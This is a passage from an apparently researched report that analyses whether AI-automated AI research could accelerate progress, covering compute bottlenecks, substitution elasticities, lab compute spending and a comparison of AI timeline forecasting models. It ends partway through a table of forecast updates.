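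This is probably the strongest numerical case for an acceleration, but it applies better to a few companies than to the whole industry. A laboratory with twice the revenue can rent twice as many chips by taking them from other users, but the laboratories can't all do that for long. Revenue also grows when customers find new uses for existing models, so better models don't explain all of the growth.

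Revenue growth is weaker evidence of acceleration than it first looks. It rose from 3.2x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. But Todd explains that OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster.

For the world economy, *y* is still tiny. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the ECI rises 45 points in that time, the second term is about 0.001. Economic growth from AI therefore can't yet do much to sustain the acceleration, whatever happens to the laboratories' own revenue.

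### Fast progress below the threshold

A forecaster can't tell which side of the threshold AI research is on by looking at how fast models improve. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point with a model that borrows an idea from epidemiology. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. In the same way, AI research amplifies itself if

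$$\frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1$$

where *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that gets through testing and training into the next model, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The threshold closely resembles that of Cunningham and colleagues, but the model adds a delay between developing a better model and getting the benefit in research.

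In this model, more money or more researchers can speed up progress without moving it across the threshold. AI research can also cross the threshold while its progress still looks ordinary. The delay limits the speed of any amplification. If the ratio is 1.5 and a development cycle takes half a year, the extra progress takes at least about ten months to double, however many experiments the laboratory runs.

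Burtsev illustrates this on a scale from today's capability, at 0, to the limit of what current methods can achieve, at 1. The scenarios call 0.5 artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 0.8 superintelligence:

| Potential research gain, *a* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The dates are illustrative, not forecasts. Burtsev set up the first row so that AGI arrives in 2050, in line with a survey of experts, and chose the values of *a* to show different kinds of behaviour. With *a* at 0.5, the ratio never reaches 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. With *a* at 3, the ratio is above 1 only briefly, but the lead gained then lasts. Feedback affects distant milestones more than near ones because it has longer to compound.

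Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but together they could, because each improvement leads to 1.1 more in total. Laboratories learn from each other, so an estimate for Anthropic alone may miss part of the feedback. Secrecy would weaken this effect, and no one has measured how much of a gain passes between companies.

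### Temporary spurts

An acceleration can also start and then stop. AI is likely to help most with the parts of model development where a computer can easily check the results. Amdahl's law then applies to compute as it does to researchers' time. If two training processes each use half of the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency only 1.8-fold, and further progress soon depends on the other process, which AI hasn't improved.

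Some improvements also have a fixed ceiling. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already reaches 50% of their theoretical maximum speed, better code can at most double the current speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts one kind of improvement and progress then slows until AI can help with another.

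METR tested how quickly this happens with NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in training speed. An AI agent found its first gains more cheaply, but largely stopped improving after a few thousand dollars of spending. This result comes from one run on one problem, but it suggests that running the same agent for longer is a poor substitute for better researchers. That would weaken another possible feedback loop, in which AI makes models cheaper to run so that laboratories can afford more AI research.

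METR's later findings at Anthropic are more favourable to continued acceleration. According to thezvi, METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic redacted that analysis. The two results are compatible if each new model can find improvements that the previous one couldn't. But a year without a slowdown wouldn't show that research can accelerate indefinitely.

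### Accelerating only on checkable tasks

For automated research to accelerate itself, AI only needs to get better at research on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which determine how useful AI is in the economy. Their condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate includes only the narrow capabilities. Models could therefore improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and chip-level optimisation while their ability to run a project or advise a client kept improving at the old rate.

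Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep raising them as efficiency grows. That might not happen if broad work needs data that laboratories can't produce automatically. Benchmark scores could then reach forecast levels early while economic effects arrive later than forecast. METR's doubling at Anthropic applies to well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether this is already happening.

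The distinction also matters within research if major advances need judgement that doesn't improve with practice on checkable problems. Mythos Preview's 64% in Anthropic's test is some evidence that judgement is improving, though the evaluations that models designed for METR suggest otherwise. In reply to this doubt, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. That's possible, but a forecast that relies on it has to assume an algorithmic breakthrough.

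### Does the loop need to be 5–10 times stronger?

In September 2026, before METR published its findings at Anthropic, Naam argued that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain an acceleration. That would put its present strength at 0.1–0.2 in the terms used above. With a return to research of 1 and a *c* of 6.5, this corresponds to AI multiplying research effort by only 1.3–1.6 over 16 ECI points.

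That range was plausible in early 2026. It includes 1.4x, the low end of METR's survey, and 1.6x, the outside estimate for research engineering in April.

Naam's range is hard to reconcile with what METR found by October. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's role in it, research effort at Anthropic has risen about fivefold, and the loop needs to be roughly 1.5 times stronger. If that effort covers 25 ECI points instead of 16, the loop needs to be about 2.4 times stronger. Naam's range could still be right for a laboratory that has gained less from AI than Anthropic, or if most of Anthropic's acceleration has another cause.

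Better measurements could narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They would also like a randomised trial that compares the output of researchers given models of different capability. That would estimate *e* directly, without asking staff to imagine how productive they would be with no AI.

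## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the acceleration?

A laboratory usually can't tell whether a new training method works until it has trained a model with it. If the laboratory had a million automated researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers would be waiting to run experiments. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on faster progress.

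Better planning would help for a while, but new ideas take more and more experiments to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the sceptics' argument that progress will slow once a laboratory has made its experiments as efficient as it can. If so, data centres and electricity limit automated research too, because a late grid connection delays the search for better algorithms as well as the next training run. Epoch AI expects longer construction times to make compute for experiments harder to get.

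The previous section combined people, AI systems and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. If the number of human and AI researchers grows but the number of experiments doesn't, the growth in research effort depends on how well the researchers can make up for the missing experiments.

### More researchers, same chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a cost-minimising laboratory increases its compute per researcher by $\sigma$%. A value near zero means that the laboratory needs researchers and compute in almost fixed proportions.

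Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the amount of experiment compute, both as multiples of today's. If they have equal weight, a standard formula for research effort is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

which becomes $\sqrt{KL}$ when $\sigma = 1$. With 100 times the researchers, the same compute and $\sigma = 0.5$, for example, effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98 times its old level.

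| Elasticity of substitution | 10x the researchers | 100x the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.71 | 2.4x | 3.9x | 6x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | no limit |

Below 1, effort cannot rise past a fixed limit, however many researchers are added. With ten times the researchers, though, the rows are still fairly close together, so a laboratory in the early stages of automation would have trouble telling which row applied to it.

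Progress can continue at the ceiling, because the ceiling rises in proportion to experiment compute. A laboratory that has reached it can increase its research effort as fast as it adds chips, but no faster. This is the situation in the forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, where experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress.

Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, but those chips couldn't run experiments at the same time. Suppose a laboratory gives half of its experiment compute to an almost unlimited AI workforce. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the ceiling drops from 2x to 1x, so research goes no faster than before. With $\sigma = 2$, a hundredfold increase in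 researchers still makes research 29 times as fast, even with half the experiment compute.

Equal weights may overstate how much researchers contribute. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With that weight on compute, having 100 times as many researchers multiplies effort by only 4.6 (the cube root of 100), even with $\sigma = 1$.

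Acceleration sustains itself only if the return to research is above 1. Using counts of published papers to measure research effort, Ho and Whitfill got central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But if compute has two thirds of the weight and stays fixed, the effective return falls to a third of those estimates, or 0.4–0.6, which is below the threshold.

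### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made what they call a first estimate of $\sigma$ for frontier AI research. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024.

They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, and chip rental prices and training compute from Epoch AI. For wages they used company accounts where they could, and otherwise job adverts and salary websites. No company had published its research compute year by year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024.

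Their first version measures how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories bought far more compute per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58 for $\sigma$. At that value, researchers and compute would be good substitutes, and automated researchers could keep speeding up progress without more chips, provided that ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly.

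The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Each operation has become much cheaper, but frontier runs have grown so much that a frontier-sized experiment now costs more relative to wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without these experiments. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

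If $\sigma$ is below 1, an intelligence explosion without more hardware requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion by themselves.

Changing the data or the way they calculated prices moved the first estimate a good deal:

| Data or method | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
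|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. But the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1, where there is a ceiling on what extra research effort alone can achieve. Its standard error is about 0.1, so it isn't clearly below 1.

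The second estimate has a more basic problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments is the same in every year of the data, so the data can't show what a laboratory does when it can run more or fewer. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

They don't claim to know which version is right. Both are among Cunningham and colleagues, who call the findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether research needs more computing power for experiments as training runs grow. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed and ask for more data.

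### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI, but only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three looks very different, perhaps because the reported training budget included many experimental runs. An error in their ratio would affect their estimates only if the factor it was off by changed from year to year.

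Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by looking at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the compute its models needed, the price of renting chips and the share of the chips' capacity that training uses.

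| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. These two companies still spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, even though companies that follow the frontier should be able to skip some experiments by copying what works. The figures are for spending, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so experiments make up a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

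High spending on experiment compute doesn't prove that researchers can't substitute for it, because a laboratory would also spend heavily on compute if the two were good substitutes and compute were cheaper. But the way compute is divided does show that a laboratory short of it for experiments can't get much more by reassigning chips. Under OpenAI's 2024 division, cancelling every final training run would free only 11% more compute for other research. R&D used about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025, so taking every chip away from customers would roughly double R&D compute, but only once, and would end most of the company's revenue.

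### Better algorithms that need bigger training runs

Compute could hold back automated research even if finding ideas took no experiments at all, because the ideas may pay off only in larger training runs. The usual accounting assumes that capability depends on *A* × *T*, so doubling algorithmic efficiency always helps as much as doubling training compute. Since Gundlach and colleagues found that most measured gains grow with scale, Cunningham and colleagues consider a deliberately extreme alternative:

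$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Suppose that *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, in arbitrary units, so *C* is 5,000. Doubling *A* to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling it again to 200 adds nothing, because the laboratory lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If the laboratory then doubles *T* to 200, capability rises to 40,000. With training compute fixed at 100, capability would stay at 10,000 however far a million automated researchers raised *A*.

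Past data would not reveal this problem. As long as algorithms keep up with compute, *C* equals *T*<sup>2</sup>. A forecaster who divides capability by compute will then attribute half of the progress to algorithms, even though all progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

The alternative explanation from Cunningham and colleagues applies here too. They suggest that laboratories found methods for large runs because they expected their runs to grow, which economists call directed technical change. If compute were the limit, one might expect laboratories to have a stock of proven designs waiting for enough chips. Directed technical change also explains why they don't, because they had little reason to develop such designs and no way to test them.

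Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have to look for methods that suit small runs. The people who compete to train NanoGPT faster keep finding improvements at a fixed scale, but these improvements may not help a frontier model.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought mainly replies that researchers could get more useful experiments out of the same number of chips. For example, they could run smaller experiments and use the results to predict what will happen at full size. As evidence that this is possible, Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs that predict how a model's error will fall as the model grows. These formulas work well for a known method, but a new method may behave differently at scale. Henry Josephson, in a guest post for Epoch AI, reports that the improvements that help large models most also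 take the most compute to find and validate.

Forethought makes a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, which holds that only near-frontier experiments count. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. The number that the leading laboratories can run may have fallen less, because their share of the world's chips has grown.

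Choosing experiments better would also save compute, especially if researchers stopped unpromising ones early. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can in some situations predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. If a laboratory could reject four out of five bad ideas without testing them, it would have far more compute for the rest. Forethought also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. That is a guess by very few people, but it concerns researchers' skill, which the formula above leaves out.

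More efficient code and algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. Past algorithmic improvements, for which there is plenty of evidence, have done this, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* If efficiency triples in a year, a laboratory can run three times as many experiments at a given level of capability. But the gain disappears if experiments have to match the frontier model's capability, because the same improvements raise that too. Better low-level code avoids this problem but has a limit. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies' chips run at 15–35% of their maximum speed during pretraining, so perfect code would give a one-time increase to three to seven times as much computation. Known gains from AI are much smaller. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, cut the training time of a language model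 by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu.

The most extreme proposal is to replace experiments by having an unlimited number of AI researchers work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Forethought presents this as a toy example to show that thinking can in principle replace compute completely. It would be very wasteful in practice, because the AI researchers themselves run on chips. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time needs about 200 billion operations to write one token, so even if each token completed one multiplication, the simulation would take about 200 billion times as many operations as running the network directly on the chip.

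Forethought concludes that $\sigma$ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. If so, a shortage of compute would hardly slow the early stages of an acceleration, when AI has multiplied research labour by up to about 1,000, but would slow it a lot by the time the multiple reached 100,000. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, added that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. The reply on behalf of the post accepted this as evidence against low values of $\sigma$, but said the evidence is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. In 2025, Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would increase 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

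### A rough check from Anthropic, and better tests

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough check that wasn't available in 2025. By the previous section's calculation, AI has raised research effort there about fivefold. With equal weights and no extra compute, that is possible only if the elasticity $\sigma$ is above 0.7. An elasticity of 0.5 would have limited the gain to 2x, and an elasticity near zero would have allowed almost no gain.

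This is evidence against a tight limit on research at today's scale, but it is weaker than the arithmetic makes it look, because Anthropic may have moved chips into experiments or used AI to get more experiments out of each chip. At the low end of METR's range, where progress sped up by only 1.3x, the required increase in effort is small enough to fit under a 2x ceiling. We also can't infer much from a fivefold increase about a hundredfold one, where the rows of the first table are much further apart.

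Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers should run experiments to answer this question, because statistics on past spending can't settle it. A laboratory could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck than sceptics think.

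Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying research labour as well as compute, and using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. They also suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The managers would be guessing, but they know their own bottlenecks better than outsiders do. Testing whether methods carry over to the frontier is expensive because it takes a frontier-sized training run. Only a few companies can afford one, and each run uses chips they could have used for their next model.

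## How do timeline models treat automated AI research?

Many timeline forecasts don't model AI doing research, so a shortage of computing power for experiments can't change their results. They project growth in computing power or extrapolate a trend, and treat AI's help to its own developers as part of the background rate of progress. Other forecasts calculate that help and feed it back into the pace of research. Their results have still differed by five years or more, partly because they assume different speed-ups in the period before AI can do all of the research.

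### Forecasts without a feedback loop

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, and then when a developer could afford that much effective compute. Better algorithms raise effective compute in this forecast, but at a rate Cotra estimated in advance, so the rate doesn't depend on how good AI systems are at research by then. Her median date for transformative AI (AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution) was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

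Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made cruder forecasts of this kind by about 2000. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029, and Legg gave it a 50% chance by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has a surprisingly good track record. Automated research may still be important, because a forecaster can get a date roughly right while being wrong about the causes.

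METR's extrapolation of its time horizon assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed interval, without modelling the causes of progress. Its dates will be too early if compute growth slows and too late if AI helps researchers more and more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker corrected for slower compute growth but not for AI's growing help.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) extends existing trends to the end of the decade. It presents the result as a baseline and gives substantial automation of AI research as one reason the baseline could prove wrong.

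Leaving automation out of a forecast causes little error while AI contributes little to research. But if AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's findings suggest, a forecast based on the old trend falls eight months further behind each year. Refitting the trend to data from 2026 corrects the current rate but still assumes that AI's contribution stops growing.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

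Tom Davidson's 2023 framework, also called the Full Takeoff Model, keeps Cotra's starting point and adds the feedback from automated AI research. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. The model's central assumption is the size of the gap in effective compute between an AI that can do 20% of those tasks and one that can do all of them.

The calculation is a loop. The share of tasks that AI can do, together with compute for experiments and for running AI, determines how much research gets done. That research makes software more efficient, at a rate set by an equation in which ideas get harder to find. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how many more tasks AI can do.

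Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold. Crossing it would take 3.4 years if effective compute grew 15x a year, as in the earlier examples. If AI made algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast throughout, effective compute would grow about 26x a year and crossing the gap would take 2.8 years. With a larger gap, the feedback would have more time to speed up progress.

With Davidson's own settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures. Updating the inputs therefore moved the date around a decade earlier, with no change in how the model treats automated research. Epoch AI's GATE model, which also includes feedback from the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

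### The AI 2027 model and its critics

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates AI research within a few years. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) uses a model to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, says its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. It was never the whole group's forecast, and Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the December 2028 his model gave.

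The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. As the horizon grows, AI speeds up research more and more. An AI halfway to the superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provides half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder made research five times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it about 2.2 times as fast.

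Critics have objected most to the shape of the time-horizon curve. The argument for superexponential growth, in which each doubling is faster than the last, is that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of any length has an infinite horizon. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the remaining doublings fit into 40 months (4/0.1), whether the horizon today is one minute or one day. If each takes only 5% less time, they fit into 80 months. The forecast date therefore depends almost entirely on this percentage, which nobody has measured well.

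With the other parameters at their medians, the model forecasts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth is superexponential and in September 2028 if it is exponential. Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after feedback and added an analysis of how much the growth assumption matters. The revision lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly.

The scenario also made predictions that people can now check. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the level predicted for that date. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading laboratories' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers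 find the models useful, but it is little evidence about whether AI speeds up research, which drives the scenario. The horizons Naam reports from inside OpenAI also fall short of the scenario.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025 with a much more detailed one. The new model has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Some of these parameters come from data, but the AI Futures Project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

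The model takes projections of compute and human staff over time as inputs. It adds the work of human coders and AI agents together to get total coding labour. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so the ones AI can't do limit the gains from automating the rest, much as in Amdahl's law. By default, the curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, so AI can reach full automation at a finite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

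Coding labour then combines with experiment compute, in the same kind of formula as in the previous section, to give an amount of experimentation, *X*. Research effort is

$$R = V \times X$$

where *V* is "research taste", the value researchers get from each experiment because they choose good directions, select the right tests and learn from the results. Jones's equation turns *R* into algorithmic efficiency. More efficiency means more effective compute, which improves both the coding and the taste of the next AI systems.

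The median setting gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 0.87, within the range of 0.83 to 1 that Forethought considers likely. If labour and compute have equal weights, ten times the coding labour produces 2.9 times as many experiments, and a hundred times the labour produces 6.8 times as many. Unlimited labour would produce at most about 100 times as many. Faster coding can therefore start an acceleration in this model, but the acceleration usually continues only if research taste also improves.

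The first milestone is the automated coder. To estimate when it will arrive, Kokotajlo and his co-authors started with the trend in METR's time horizon and guessed what horizon, at 80% reliability, an AI would need to qualify. Kokotajlo's median guess was a horizon of three years. They then adjusted the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for help from AI, and for superexponential growth.

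The next stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR), an AI that matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. How long this takes depends on how good AI's research taste already is when coding becomes fully automated, how quickly it improves, and how short the laboratory is of compute for experiments.

After that, the model covers AI improving itself without human researchers, up to superintelligence and the limits of what is possible. If only research taste kept improving, with no extra compute or coding labour, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last in the median case. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get shorter.

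The AI 2027 model assumed that each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at that rate, compared with 45 months if each takes 20% longer than the one before. The new model also includes growing compute, which makes its progress faster than in this comparison. In Lifland's version, the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year is 26%.

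With Lifland's settings, the model put the automated coder in late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages, which it leaves out. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029.

The forecasts still depend heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With exponential instead of superexponential growth, the date in Kokotajlo's version moves five years later, to 2034. If the horizon also doubles every four months, as it has recently, the date is 2030. Kwa reports that changing the superexponential parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

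### Why the superhuman coder moved back five years

The new model put the older milestone, the superhuman coder, in December 2031. That is five years later than the AI 2027 model with superexponential growth and just over three years later than with exponential growth. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay roughly as follows:

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
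| Research needs experiment compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Other new estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The first change corrects an oversight in the AI 2027 model, which implicitly assumed that algorithmic improvements don't get harder to find. If AI permanently doubled research effort while efficiency was growing 3x a year, the old model would add an extra year of algorithmic progress every year. In Jones's equation with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, doubling research effort eventually makes efficiency only twice what it would have been without AI's help. That is a lead of less than eight months of algorithmic progress, and it grows beyond that only if AI's help increases.

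The speed-up itself also became smaller. Half of the reduction comes from fixing a bug in how the old model estimated the uplift from AI systems that fall between today's and the superhuman coder. The other half comes from interpolating less optimistically between those two points.

The second row of the table belongs partly with the first, because extra coding labour achieves less when experiments need scarce compute. Up to three of the five years therefore come from weaker feedback. The group says these modelling changes affected its views more than new evidence did. The correction for diminishing returns is sound, but the smaller uplift was a judgement call, and METR's findings at Anthropic later suggested it was too pessimistic.

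### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa wanted a model that people could understand more easily and that didn't depend on the time horizon. His version has eight parameters and two main equations. In this report's symbols, with *C* for compute and *L* for human labour,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} A^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\left(E_{1/2}/(CA)\right)^{v}}$$

Here *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and $E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which it can do half of them. People work only on the remaining tasks, so dividing *L* by 1 − *f* accounts for the extra labour each of those tasks gets. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much labour and compute contribute, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

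Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could already do 25–50% of AI research tasks and algorithmic efficiency was growing 5x a year. In the model, compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, while staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. The median date for 99% automation is in the second half of 2032 (the note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032).

Most of the model's assumptions are deliberately conservative. It assumes that AI never reaches 100% automation, never develops superhuman taste as a separate skill, and can't make up for unautomated tasks by doing more of the others. It is more optimistic than the AI Futures Model in one respect, since it assumes that labour and compute can replace each other well enough that neither imposes an absolute ceiling.

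The feedback has little effect on the date. With every parameter in the middle of its range, a rough calculation with Kwa's equations gives 99% automation in early 2033. If AI's help to researchers stays frozen at its January 2026 level, the date moves only to autumn 2033. The effect is small because $\alpha$ is only about 0.2. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human attention, but that raises research output only 2.6-fold.

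The speed at which better AI turns into more automation, *v*, matters much more. If effective compute grows 13x a year, the starting rate in Kwa's model, automation takes three years to rise from 37.5% to 99% at the fast end of his range for *v* and more than eight at the slow end. In his own tests, *v* and $\beta$, which sets how fast ideas get harder to find, have the largest effects. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

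Kwa's model is hard to reconcile with METR's later work at Anthropic. Those findings seem to require that AI make algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. In the model, AI would already have to do about 98% of research tasks to achieve this if $\alpha$ is in the middle of Kwa's range, and 92% if it is at the top. Nothing else known about Anthropic suggests that AI does so much of its research. Either research labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or METR has attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

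These are the models as first published:

| Model | Date | Treatment of compute | Treatment of automated research | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Training compute, anchored to the brain | Left out | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Davidson's framework | 2023 | Training, experiments and running AI | AI does a growing share of R&D tasks | AGI | 2040 |
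| Epoch AI's GATE | 2025 | As Davidson, plus investment from a growing economy | As Davidson | AGI | 2034 |
| METR's time-horizon trend | 2025 | Assumed to continue as before | Held at its past contribution | One-month horizon, 50% reliability | February 2028, from 16 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* | 2025 | Existing trends continue | Left out, but named as a risk to the baseline | None | None |
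| AI 2027 model | April 2025 | Projected growth, but no experiment compute | Growing uplift without diminishing returns | Superhuman coder | 2027–2028 |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | Slower growth, with experiment compute as a limit | AI improves coding, then taste, with diminishing returns | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | Growth slows after 2029 | AI does a growing share of tasks, never all | 99% automation of AI research | Mid to late 2032 |

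### How the forecasts moved in April and August 2026

Since December 2025, the AI Futures Project has brought its dates forward in three updates:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | – | Mid-2032 |
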